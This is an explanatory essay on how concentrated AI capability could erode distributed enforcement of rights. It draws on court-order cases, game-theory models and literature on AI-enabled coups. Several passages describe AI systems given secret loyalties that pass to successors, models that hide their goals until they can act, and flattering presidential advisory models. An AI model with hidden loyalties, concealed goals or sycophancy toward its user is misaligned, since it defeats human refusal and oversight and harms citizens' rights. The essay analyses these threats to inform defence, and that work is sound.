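# How the concentration of AI capability affects the distributed enforcement of rights and law

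## Who enforces a right, and where AI capability comes in

Distributed enforcement of rights and law depends on many separate people or bodies, each able to act or refuse, with no one person in charge of them all. Most legal systems rely on it heavily. For example, a tenant sues a landlord, a deputy sheriff delivers the papers, and a jury decides who is right. Outside court, suppliers stop giving credit to a shopkeeper who cheats them.

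AI systems have begun to do some of the same work. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and US federal judges who have used AI output to research and draft opinions. Kolt expects that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could later detect tax evasion, issue traffic citations and eventually choose which laws to enforce and against whom.

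A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is a company, agency or person that puts one to use. Frontier capability means what the most capable AI systems can do at a given time. If few developers or deployers hold it, and enforcement work moves from people to AI systems, fewer people may be able to act or refuse. People disagree about whether this would happen and whether it would leave anyone's rights less protected.

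### From a right to the thing itself

A right is a legally recognised claim that others must do something for the holder, pay her something, or leave her alone. A judgment is a court's binding decision on who must do what. Enforcement is anything people do to bring about what a right or judgment requires, from a neighbour snubbing someone who ignores it to a deputy towing away a car.

Coercive capacity is the practical ability to make others comply, by force, seizure or exclusion, or by cutting off something they need. Police forces have it, and so does a company that can switch off a service a hospital depends on. It is narrower than power, which Stead and Hobbs define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (borrowing from Max Weber) as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. A gifted speaker may have power in that sense without any coercive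 capacity. Judges have very little coercive capacity of their own, so a judgment has effect only if someone complies with it or enforces it.

Officials have the power to enforce a court judgment, but the person who wins an ordinary lawsuit has to get them to use it. New York Courts, in *Will the Court collect (enforce) the judgment?*, tells winners that the court will not collect the money for them and that payment is not guaranteed, although the judgment stays valid for 20 years. In California, a winner can collect from the loser's wages, but she must first get a writ of execution, the court paper that authorises the sheriff to collect, according to California Courts in *How to collect your money*. The sheriff or another officer then deals with the employer, because the winner is not allowed to.

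### Three kinds of distributed enforcement

Peer enforcement is done by people who hold no office, such as customers who stop buying from a cheat or traders who refuse to deal with him. The economics of law calls this collective punishment, meaning that many individuals each withdraw cooperation from someone judged to have done wrong, not that a group is punished for one member's act. Shunning a trading partner means giving up the benefits of dealing with him, so people tend to do it only if they have heard about the wrong and expect enough others to join in.

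Claimants, juries, local governments and regulators have independent initiative, meaning that the law gives them a role and they can start or decide a matter without the permission of whoever is in charge. They may still be closely connected to the wrongdoer. For example, New York City's police and its Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH) belong to the same city government, but in OATH's *Police Dep't v. Cunningham* (2025) an administrative judge ruled that the police could not keep a seized vehicle while they sued to confiscate it permanently. The police had not shown that returning it would pose a heightened risk to public safety.

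Official compliance means that people inside the state, such as clerks, police officers and soldiers, carry out orders, including court orders. Those who give orders depend on these officials, who may refuse. This dependence limits their power, and that limit is the refusal check. But a police officer who can refuse an unlawful order from the mayor can also refuse a lawful one from a judge.

### The seized truck

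Suppose city police stop a driver and seize her pickup truck because they wrongly suspect it has carried drugs. A court orders the department to return the truck. She gets it back only if each of the following people does their part.

1. The owner has to notice who has the truck and that she may ask for it back, which depends on the police telling her. In New York City they must give the driver a notice at the arrest and serve the registered owner within five business days, according to a guide from OATH. Scott Bressette of Wyoming learned where his truck was about five months after police took it, from papers that the prosecution had handed to his lawyer. The towing company wanted $14,000, which he did not have.
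2. She has to decide that the truck is worth a fight. A critic of forfeiture quoted in High Plains Reader's *The truck that almost changed civil asset forfeiture laws* thought that owners of a car worth $5,000 or less would not bother, and that the state would keep it.
3. She or a lawyer has to file the right paper in the right court and argue it. Bressette filed a motion in his criminal case. By the time a judge heard it, the towing company had auctioned the truck, and the Wyoming Supreme Court's *Bressette v. State* (2025) held that no judge could, on such a motion, order the police to return what they no longer had or make the state pay for it. He would need a separate civil suit.
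4. The police and their lawyers have to respond, and could end the matter by handing over the keys. In a case from Galveston County, Texas, the federal appeals judge Alvin B. Rubin described sheriff's police who soon decided that a young man's pickup was not stolen. The owner kept asking for it. Almost five months passed before a justice of the peace ordered its return.
5. A judge has to decide for the owner, and to write an order without a hole in it. One Florida judge ordered the return of a truck on 22 July 1986 and set no date for compliance. The owners got it back in July 1988.
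6. Someone, usually a government lawyer, has to serve the order on the people who hold the truck.
7. The officer in charge of the pound has to release it. Police in Tacoma, Washington, declined to give back a small amount of marijuana that a judge had ordered them to return, and Reason's *Tacoma Police Face Contempt Charge over Refusal to Return Man's Marijuana* (2013) has the judge telling the city's lawyer to "appeal or comply".
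8. If the truck does not come, the owner has to go back to court and ask for a finding of contempt, that is, of punishable disobedience. The order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Torrealba Mendez v. Bondi* (2026) leaves this to the claimant: if the government fails to return his property, he may file again.
9. The judge has to be willing to compel. In the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State of Ohio v. McClain Durst* (2025), a trial judge had refused to hold the state in contempt of the court's own order to return a phone, and the appeal judges reversed him.
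10. Someone has to collect the fine or make the arrest.

Someone has to serve a court's order on the agency that must obey it. *Lessons From the Minnesota Civil Contempt Case* (Parloff, 2026) describes a case in which this step failed. On 9 February 2026 a federal judge, Laura Provinzino, ordered the immigration agency ICE to release a detainee, Rigoberto Soto Jimenez, in Minnesota and return his belongings. The government's lawyer was an army lawyer on loan, new to federal court, who had handled at least 126 such cases in about a month. He received the order the next morning but did not pass it to ICE's legal office. Soto Jimenez's own lawyer sent it to the detention centre in El Paso and got no answer. ICE then released Soto Jimenez in Texas, without his driver's licence or consular identity card. At a hearing on 18 February, none of the three government representatives knew where his belongings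 were. Provinzino fined the government's lawyer $500 a day, starting the next day if the documents were still missing. They arrived that day, so he paid nothing.

The district's chief judge had already listed 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, all in January, and called the list an understatement. MPR News' *Federal judge weighs contempt for U.S. Attorney over ICE property dispute* (2026) reports that in March another judge there made the U.S. Attorney appear in person over belongings that ICE had not returned to freed detainees. The cases can show where enforcement fails, but not how often. These figures come from one district during an extraordinary surge of arrests, and they don't count the orders that officials obeyed. The truck cases have a similar bias, since disputes that end quietly seldom reach an appeal court.

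Enforcement of a court order can fail in at least two ways, which call for different remedies. According to the government's lawyers, the Minnesota order failed because of overload. Software that sent every order to the right desk and flagged every missed deadline might well have prevented that. The same software would have done little in Tacoma, where the police knew about the order and did not want to obey it. The Florida case lies somewhere between. The highway patrol had passed the truck to the state's transport department, which spent nearly $20,000 making it safe and usable, kept using it, and resisted giving it up. The Supreme Court of Florida called this an outright refusal and let the owners claim compensation for the two lost years (*In re Forfeiture of 1976 Kenworth Tractor Trailer Truck*, 1990).

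The $500 fine also put pressure on a named person, after an order addressed to the government at large had failed for nine days to get Soto Jimenez his documents back. If an automated system had held the documents, the judge would have had to find whoever controlled it and pressure them instead. That could be easy or very hard, depending on who they are. Parloff argues that pressuring the officials most responsible in Minnesota was nearly impossible, because the appropriate tool was criminal contempt, and the president and his senior officials decide whom to prosecute and whom to pardon.

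### Forms of concentration

Concentration of AI capability is the degree to which frontier capability, and control over its use, rests with a few people or organizations. It depends on how far ahead the leaders are as well as how many there are. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one, it matters little that only three companies have the best. Stead and Hobbs also count access to hardware, since three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

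The most familiar form of concentration is a small number of developers. Kolt worries that agents that look separate would run on a handful of base models and share their flaws and leanings, so mistakes that many lawyers and judges would once have had to make one by one could all happen at once. A secret loyalty, which is a disposition deliberately hidden in an AI system to serve one person or group, would spread in the same way. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes how systems with such loyalties could end up inside governments and armies. This concentration first puts independent initiative at risk, which is worth having only if the bodies that exercise it can reach different answers. It also puts official compliance at risk once the state's own agencies run on the same models.

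Even if there are many developers, there may also be few deployers, because only some organisations are allowed to use the best systems or can afford to run them in large numbers. One side of a lawsuit could then have thousands of AI systems working on its case against a single lawyer. Peer enforcement also suffers, because people cannot easily shun a firm whose services they need for their jobs. Stead and Hobbs fear that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and whole industries.

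If one government user dominates AI capability, the main risk is to officials' compliance with the law. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and that loyal AI systems could let a leader rule without one. Kolt adds that a state able to detect and punish every minor infraction might penalise people before they could challenge the law in court.

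Unequal access within one organisation is the hardest form of concentration to see from outside. Hadshar notes that companies already use some models they have not released, and that as AI replaces employees, a very small number of people could wield an organisation's full power. A country might have ten rival developers and still have one person in effective control of each, with no colleagues left who would refuse to take part or tell someone.

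| Form | Enforcement most exposed | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Independent initiative | The owner's lawyer, the city's lawyer and the judge's clerk all rely on one model, which misreads forfeiture law |
| Few deployers | Independent initiative; peer enforcement | The city files more AI-drafted motions than the owner's lawyer can read; local garages depend on the city's AI supplier and cannot boycott it |
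| One dominant government user | Official compliance | Software runs the pound and follows the department's instructions, whatever the judge has ordered |
| Unequal access within one organisation | Official compliance | Only the police chief can instruct that software, so an officer willing to release the truck has no means of doing so |

These arguments are about what could happen. Hadshar thinks the danger is grave but also gives reasons it may not materialize. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, those who are behind may catch up, and competition may give most people access to strong models. People who hold power today, including voters, would also fight to keep it.

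### Five views

There are five competing views about what concentration would do to rights. The first is that rights survive because force needs many willing people, so machines that could replace soldiers and police would remove the check that comes from their ability to refuse. The second is that law is a coordination equilibrium, in which people obey because they expect others to, so AI matters to the extent that it disturbs those expectations. Defenders of a strong central enforcer reply that scattered enforcement has often failed the weak, and Soto Jimenez might agree that he lacked someone who could make an agency obey. Supporters of the other two views think AI itself could help protect rights. Advocates of law-following AI want systems that refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to, and advocates of wide access want claimants, local governments and ordinary people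 to have capable models.

Much of the disagreement is about why those who control the use of force obey courts. Kolt traces an old split over why anyone obeys law. John Austin and Oliver Wendell Holmes tied law to sanctions, whereas H. L. A. Hart held that people in a working legal system accept its rules as standards for their own conduct. If people obey mainly because of sanctions, a shift in coercive capacity changes whose law counts. If they obey mainly because they accept the rules, the outcome depends on whether AI can replace them and on what is built into the systems that do. Views also differ on whether people injured by AI developers can enforce their rights against those developers, and on how much earlier concentrations of power, in armies, railways or states, help explain this one.

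## The view that rights hold because force needs many willing people

The first of the five views is that rights are protected mainly because violating them takes the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. A mayor who wanted to seize trucks from innocent people, for example, would need officers to stop the drivers, a company to tow the trucks, clerks to handle the paperwork and a public that put up with it.

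The best case for this view draws on two models from political economy, neither of which is about AI. Barry Weingast modeled when citizens will defend other citizens' rights, and Roger Myerson modeled why a ruler has to keep his promises to the people who put him in power.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. They can restrain a ruler if they act together, but their different positions make this hard. His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. Cason and Mui (2012) built a laboratory version of it in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, and the numbers here are theirs unless marked otherwise.

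The ruler moves first. He can leave both groups alone, take from one of them, or take from both. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge works, and the taking fails only if both groups challenge. Each group he takes from loses 6 units, of which he gains only 3 because the taking destroys the rest. If he takes from just one group, he gives 1 of his 3 units to the other to keep it from challenging him.

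Assume that a challenge costs each group 1 unit. (This figure is an assumption, but it reproduces a threshold that Cason and Mui report and that comes up below.) Compared with a round in which the ruler leaves everyone alone, the payoffs are then:

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes from A, and neither group challenges | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He takes from A, and only A challenges | +2 | −7 | +1 |
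| He takes from A, and both challenge | no gain | −1 | −1 |
| He takes from both, and neither challenges | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He takes from both, and both challenge | no gain | −1 | −1 |

Suppose they play only once and the ruler takes from A. The bribe leaves group B better off than before, and if B challenged the ruler it would lose the bribe and suffer further losses, so it stays passive. A can see that B will stay passive and that a challenge by A alone would only add to its losses, so A gives in too. This can happen even if B doesn't dislike A, as long as B is unwilling to take losses to defend A's rights. Since the ruler can always do this to one group or the other, he has no reason to leave both alone.

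The result can change if the same three players meet repeatedly. Suppose each group challenges every taking, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same, and stops challenging for good once the other lets a taking pass. The ruler leaves both groups alone until one of them lets a taking pass, then takes from both in every round. When the ruler robs A, B loses 2 units today if it defends A, and 6 units in every later round if it doesn't. If a unit in the next round is worth *d* units today, those later losses add up to 6*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 2 whenever *d* is above 1/4. Cason and Mui report the same threshold. So B will defend A even if it cares only modestly about its own future, and a ruler who expects both groups to challenge him leaves them alone.

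This works only if both groups recognise the same acts as violations. Drivers in group A may think that police who keep a truck without a hearing are thieves, while people in group B think the police are fighting drugs. B then sees nothing to challenge, and A concludes that B has abandoned it. An agreed limit solves this. If both groups have already accepted that police may keep a vehicle for at most two weeks without a hearing, then on the fifteenth day everyone knows the police have broken the rule, and each group can expect the other to act. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because officials respect them out of self-interest. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) adds that constitutions often form out of crises. One of his main examples is England's Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced James II and set terms for his successors.

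According to an account quoted by Econlib, the US Constitution survived partly because enough Federalist voters agreed with Thomas Jefferson that their own side was abusing its powers, and they voted out President John Adams, a Federalist, in the election of 1800.

Agreed limits make a good outcome possible but don't guarantee it. Cason and Mui point out that, even if the game goes on indefinitely, it is also stable for the ruler to rob A in every round while B looks on. They also noticed that Weingast had left out the ability of a ruler who remembers past rounds to rob group B next, as punishment for anyone in it who stands up for A.

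Researchers tested this on 378 students, who played for money in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions did not mention rulers or rights. In an earlier experiment, when strangers met for one round at a time and could not communicate, leaders took from someone in 92.5% of the later rounds. That fell to 67.4% when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, and to below 45% when the two responders could also send each other private messages. Leaders also targeted people who resisted. In nine of the eight-round games in which the leader kept taking, only the beneficiary (the responder the leader had not taken from) challenged the leader in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader then targeted that person. When the researchers shuffled the responders' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, beneficiaries challenged 30.2%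 of the time instead of 12.8%.

We can learn little about real governments from these percentages, because a student who risks a few dollars is in a very different position from a police officer who risks his pension. The direction of the effects seems more likely to carry over. People stood up for others more often when they could talk in private and when the leader could not identify them. A follow-up, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), found the same rates of taking and resistance when a small group made each player's decisions.

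In the laboratory game, the rules ensure that the taking fails if both groups challenge it. In a real country, that outcome depends on taxpayers who stop paying, voters who turn out, workers who strike, and soldiers who decline to fire on a crowd. If the ruler had a force that worked without any of these people, A and B could both challenge and still lose their property, plus the cost of the challenge. No agreed limit would help them, however well they coordinated.

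### The ruler's own supporters

A ruler also needs supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that they are the first constraint on him, before the wider population.

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects the income of an island and has to fight off challengers who arrive at random. He needs captains to fight for him, and they will do it only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. But once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. The captains can foresee this, so a ruler whom nobody can make keep his promises has trouble recruiting anyone.

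Myerson gives a numerical example. Taking a year as the unit of time, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger turns up every five years on average, fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Suppose the ruler and his rivals have 30 captains each, so that he wins half his battles. A captain will then fight for a promised income of at least

5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5 a year.

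Thirty captains cost the ruler 75 a year out of his 90, which leaves him 15. Allowing for the chance that he loses a battle, that income is worth 100 to him today. If he cheated all the captains, and their only response was to stay home from the next battle, he would keep the full 90 a year until a challenger removed him, which would be worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and since the captains know this, none of them would sign up.

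The ruler can solve this problem by giving his captains the means to remove him. If they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, he gets nothing by cheating, which is worse than the 100 he gets by keeping his word. This is why Myerson thinks that a strong ruler needs a court, where the captains gather and can notice that one of them has stopped coming, ask why, and act together. A ruler who dealt with each captain separately, so that they couldn't talk to each other, could not raise any force against rivals with 30 captains.

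Myerson's argument is a strong one for the claim that limits on rulers can be in the rulers' own interest. It is weaker as an argument for everyone else's rights, because the captains guard their own pay. In the example they receive 83% of the island's revenue, some of which may have come from people like the owner of the truck. Myerson acknowledges that the essential bargain is between the leader and his active supporters, and that the general population is not a party to it. The argument extends to ordinary people's rights only with the added premise that modern governments need a great many supporters of very different kinds. A president who depends on hundreds of thousands of soldiers, clerks and technicians, rather than on 30 captains, needs the support of people whose relatives include ordinary citizens like the truck's owner.

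In Myerson's model, the captains have power over the ruler only because they are free to stay home instead of fighting for him. The paper does not discuss machines, but a machine army would take that power away. The ruler would still have to pay for the army and keep it running. He would not have to make it any promises, so he would gain nothing from a court that could remove him.

### Loyal machines in place of helpers

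*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts, as Myerson does, from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. It then supposes that AI systems come to outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that robots become able to replace soldiers completely. In this scenario, governments and armies rush to deploy these systems because they fear falling behind their rivals. A head of state presses for the military systems to put his commands first, whatever the law says. Once enough of them do, he can stage a coup without winning over any soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience may achieve little, because he can replace the strikers too. Later he can also replace the people who backed him, leaving nobody in the position of Myerson's captains.

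This chain is weakest at the point of adoption. Before machines replace anyone, generals, legislators and purchasing officers have to agree to buy them and to put them all under one person's command. These people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that, at this stage, governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to carry out a coup.

They also describe ways around it, and these seem to me the more worrying part of their case.

 

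One way to gain force without many willing people is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive might replace most of the staff with AI systems that answer only to him, then have those systems build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army would eventually buy some of them. The buyers would have no reason to refuse, because they would believe they had approved systems that obey the law. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already built demonstration systems that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. They expect armies to test carefully but think a hidden loyalty could still be missed, especially if the company is technically far ahead of the people checking its work.

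The other is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons without human engineers who might alert the press, or to hack into the robots and drones an army already has. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The people in control would not need to capture the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

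This argument depends on how close AI is to doing the work of soldiers and officials, which is a separate question. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that seizing power this way would require AI far more capable than what existed then, and that AI systems' open or secret loyalties would matter only once governments and armies were using them. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

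### Weaker checks without a coup

Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that checks could also lose their effect without a coup. Elections would still take place and judges would still sit, but once AI had replaced most employees, there would be fewer people to uphold these formal checks. If a judge orders a police department to return a truck, for example, the department is more likely to obey if it employs people who think court orders matter.

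In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues more specifically that AI will concentrate power in the American presidency through five mechanisms. He thinks none of them requires artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, and he expects all five to be achievable with existing tools or within a few years.

Several of Rozenshtein's concerns bear directly on Weingast's game. One is emergency powers. Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, and this power has been limited because emergencies used to end. Rozenshtein fears that constant AI-enabled attacks on power grids and banks would justify a permanent emergency. Citizens would then find it hard to agree on when the president had overstepped, because the ordinary limits would never be in force. He also describes information dominance, in which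 the government floods the public with messages tailored to each reader. In his example, a parent in Ohio and the law student next door receive quite different stories about the same presidential scandal. A and B can hardly respond to an event together if they don't see the same event.

A third mechanism arises in national security, where AI systems are secret and even their designers cannot fully explain them. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign probe of the electrical grid. An American AI system chooses and completes a counterattack in about three minutes, and an officer hears about it only afterward, so nobody has a chance to refuse to carry it out. Rozenshtein also expects AI to let the government enforce every rule against everyone, which would remove the discretion that officials now use to spare people.

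The remaining mechanism is control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein, who once worked at the Department of Justice, describes a bureaucracy of nearly three million people that presidents have never really been able to direct. Civil servants stall, misread instructions, or don't know what the president wants. He suggests that a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president has never thought about. Rozenshtein asks whether stalling by civil servants helps protect Americans from tyranny, though lawyers who favour a "unitary executive", in which the president controls all executive decisions, tend to see it as a defect.

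He has some evidence for this mechanism, but not much. He reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump, used Meta's Llama 2 model to review and classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government, and later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He argues that a system that can do that could also look for dissent. He may be right, but sorting email replies is a much more limited task than steering decisions in 400 agencies.

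Rozenshtein's argument is important because it applies even if everyone keeps their job. Davidson and colleagues worry that the people who might refuse will be replaced, while in Rozenshtein's account those people stay but a machine reads what they write. That is close to the condition in Cason and Mui's experiment where leaders could see who had resisted. Beneficiaries in that condition resisted less than half as often as they did when leaders could not see who had resisted.

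### A hundred officers and a hundred copies

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the number of people and their independence matter to this view. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 comply without reporting it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is about 99.4%. If the officers are replaced with 100 copies of one AI model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, and the copies all decide alike, the chance that at least one refuses is only 5%, because either all of them refuse or none do.

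Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Who must carry out the order | Chance of at least one refusal or report |
|---|---|
| 100 officers, 5% each, independent | 99.4% |
| 100 officers, 1% each, independent | 63.4% |
| 100 officers, 0.1% each, independent | 9.5% |
| 10 officers, 5% each, independent | 40.1% |
| 100 officers who half the time are all too frightened, and otherwise refuse at 10% each | 50.0% |
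| 100 copies of one model that all decide alike, 5% | 5.0% |

A ruler can therefore weaken the check in several ways without using robots. He can watch his officers closely enough that each becomes less likely to refuse, which is Rozenshtein's worry. He can also arrange for the job to need only ten people. The row with the frightened officers is probably the most realistic, since soldiers share training, commanders and rumours. Each officer in that row still refuses 5% of the time on average, but because they become afraid at the same times, the chance that at least one refuses drops by half.

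The calculation also counts a single refusal as a success, which is generous, because if one officer refuses to seize a truck, his sergeant can send another. A single report to a judge or a newspaper may do more, but only if the recipient can act on it. Suppose instead that stopping the order takes at least ten refusals out of 100. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance of that is only about 2.8%. With identical copies it is still 5%, because they all make the same choice. So identical copies would be slightly more likely than independent people to stop an order that only a mass refusal could stop.

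Copies of one model may not always decide alike, either. They may receive different instructions and see different parts of the plan, and a model's output usually involves some randomness. A government might also use models from several developers. If copies decide partly alike, the chance of at least one refusal is somewhere between 5% and 99.4%, and the number of copies isn't enough to determine where. The 5% figure also depends on the system. Designers of law-following AI want it to refuse unlawful orders almost every time, while a secretly loyal system would almost never refuse its master's orders.

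A person who refuses an order remembers it and may tell others, but if a copy of an AI model refuses, the person giving the order may be able to close the session, reword the request and try again. Unless someone else keeps a record, only that person will know about the first attempt.

### Officials who obey

The obvious objection to this view is that people have often gone along with terrible orders. During the Second World War, American soldiers and officials forced Japanese Americans out of their homes and held them in camps. This took a great many willing people, and there were far too few refusals to stop it. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Korematsu*, which Rozenshtein lists among his examples of judges deferring to presidents in an emergency. In Minnesota in January 2026, ICE's human staff did not guarantee that the agency would obey judges. The chief judge there listed 96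 orders that it had violated.

People who hold this view have two decent replies. The calculation above already assumes that 95 officers in 100 obey, so the check can still work despite widespread obedience, as long as a few refusals are enough. They can also argue that the record of orders given is a misleading sample. A ruler who expects his officers to refuse will often not give the order, so history contains many unlawful orders that officials obeyed and few traces of the ones that fear of refusal prevented.

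The second reply makes the view hard to test, because its defenders can explain obedience by saying that the ruler chose an order his officials would accept, and the absence of an order by saying that the check deterred him. The absence of an order is therefore not enough to show that the check worked. Historians would need cases in which a ruler planned an unlawful order and dropped it because he doubted that his own people would carry it out. A private diary or the minutes of a meeting might show this.

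A more damaging form of the objection comes from Weingast's own game, in which a ruler does best by taking from one group and paying off the other. Students in Cason and Mui's experiment soon learned this. Leaders who tried to take from both responders in the first ten rounds met successful joint resistance 69% of the time, and after those rounds 95.5% of all takings were from only one responder. Officials belong to groups too, and an officer is less likely to refuse an order against people he fears or looks down on. So the need for willing people probably does more to stop a ruler from robbing everyone than to protect an unpopular minority. Replacing officers with obedient machines would then harm the majority more than the people whom this need had already failed to protect, though even they would lose the occasional officer who ignored an offence or leaked a document.

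### One model in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, replies to Rozenshtein. DiNapoli agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but disagrees about the main way it would do so. Rozenshtein imagines many copies of a model imposing the president's wishes throughout the bureaucracy, whereas DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information for the president. It might have separate AI agents for defence, finance and foreign affairs, each drawing on classified data, and the president would consult it before making decisions. DiNapoli considers this inevitable because company executives and the president's subordinates already use AI in this way.

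If DiNapoli is right, the president's orders still go to the hundred human officers for now, and each of them can still refuse. But the president needs advisers less. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy relied on a committee of senior officials, any of whom could argue with him, warn him or resign. DiNapoli worries that a model that tended to flatter its user would create an echo chamber at the top of the government. Fewer people would then hear of a bad plan early enough to object.

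But DiNapoli does not show that Rozenshtein's version would fail. A president could have both a model in the Oval Office to help him decide what he wants and copies in the agencies to help him check that he is getting it.

DiNapoli also lists a few legal limits that would remain. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still forbid using the model for unlawful surveillance of people in the United States. The Constitution may require the president to make certain decisions himself, such as whether to approve a bill, and it is unclear whether AI agents could lawfully replace cabinet members. Federal law on presidential records would probably cover some of what the model produced, and Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it kept logs of the president's questions and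 its answers. Such logs would help an investigator afterwards but would not stop an order on the day the president gave it, and people in the White House would have to be willing to keep them.

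## The view that law holds because people expect it to hold

A hundred officers may all be free to refuse an order and still carry it out, because each expects the others to obey. But an officer who is sure that his colleagues, the courts and the newspapers will all treat the order as unlawful has good reason to refuse it. People who hold the second of the five views, that law is a coordination equilibrium, think law holds mostly because of such expectations. If they are right, it matters less who is strongest than whether people still agree on what counts as a wrong and still trust one another to respond to it.

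The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast give the most careful version of this view in *What is Law?* (2011), where they ask whether law could exist without police, sheriffs or anyone else who can compel people. Their account is closely related to Weingast's game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. They count an order as legal only if an identifiable body deliberately decides which acts are wrongful, people mostly avoid those acts, and anyone who commits one faces a penalty, which can be a boycott by ordinary people. This definition excludes habits that developed without anyone deciding on them.

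### A miller and two bakers

The model has one seller and two buyers, who deal with each other forever. Suppose the seller is a miller and the buyers are two bakers, Ann and Ben. The occupations and figures here are only illustrations. Each baker pays the miller $10,000 in advance for a year's flour, which is worth $20,000 to the baker and costs the miller $5,500 to supply properly. Everyone values a dollar received next year at 90 cents today. From here on, all sums are in thousands of dollars.

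Each year there is a 20% chance, for each baker, that the miller finds a way to save the whole 5.5 by doing something the baker considers a breach, which makes the flour worthless to that baker. Each baker has a private standard for what counts as a breach. Ann bakes for hotels before dawn, so flour that arrives at six in the morning is no use to her. Ben doesn't mind the hour, but he makes pastry and needs fine flour. Neither can predict how the other would judge a delivery, and the miller can't predict either of them. Their standards may also change as their businesses do. Hadfield and Weingast regard this variety as good for an economy, but it makes cheating hard to define.

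Suppose the miller has a chance to cheat Ann. His profit over this year and the next depends on who then stops buying from him:

| What the miller does | Who boycotts him next year | Two-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his bargain with both | Nobody | 17.1 |
| Cheats Ann | Ann | 18.55 |
| Cheats Ann | Ann and Ben | 14.5 |

If he is honest, he makes 4.5 from each baker, or 9 this year and another 9 next year, which is worth 8.1 today. If he cheats Ann, he makes 14.5 this year. A boycott by Ann alone then costs him only 4.05, which is less than the 5.5 he saved. If Ben stays away too, the boycott costs him 8.1 and cheating no longer pays. In general, for a price *P*, a cost *c* and a discount factor *d*, a one-year boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join when

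*dP*/(1 + *d*) < *c* < 2*dP*/(1 + 2*d*).

Here that means flour costs the miller between 4.74 and 6.43 to supply. Ann could protect herself if it cost less than 4.74, and even both bakers together could not stop him if it cost more than 6.43.

So far Ben has no reason to help. He doesn't care what happens to Ann, and boycotting the miller would lose him an average profit of 6 a year, even if the miller cheats at every chance (20 in four years out of five, minus the 10 he pays every year). Even if Ben did care, he wouldn't know when to boycott, because he can't tell whether the miller has cheated Ann or she is just fussy. And the miller can't avoid a breach he can't foresee.

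### A judge without a sheriff

Now suppose a judge sits in the market and rules publicly on which deliveries are wrongful, but can't fine or arrest anyone. Her rulings supply what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic. Their examples of institutions that do this include English common law, rabbinical teachings, the United States Supreme Court and village elders who explain local custom.

The judge will sometimes disagree with a baker about which breaches are wrongful. Let *r* be the share of the breaches a baker objects to that the judge would also call wrongful. If everyone expects both bakers to boycott the miller after any ruling against him, he avoids the breaches the judge would condemn, and a baker's average profit rises from 6 to 6 + 4*r*.

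If the judge agrees with Ben half the time, he makes 8 a year. Suppose the miller slips up one day, Ann complains, and the judge rules for her. Ben could go on buying and keep his 6 for the year. But Ann and the miller would conclude that he no longer valued the judge's rulings enough to back them. Ann would stop boycotting on his behalf, the miller would go back to cheating them both, and Ben would lose 2 in every later year. Those losses are worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 today, three times what he would save, so he joins the boycott for his own sake. He would do so whenever *r*, the share of the time the judge agrees with him, was above 1/6, so he would put up with a judge who overlooked four out of five of the breaches he minded.

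This is how people in the model come to give something up to punish wrongs against others without being motivated by kindness. The problem also differs from simpler kinds of coordination, such as driving on the right, where people lose nothing by doing what others do. Ben needs to know what Ann will do, and he also has to expect the law to benefit him enough in future to make up for the 6 he gives up now.

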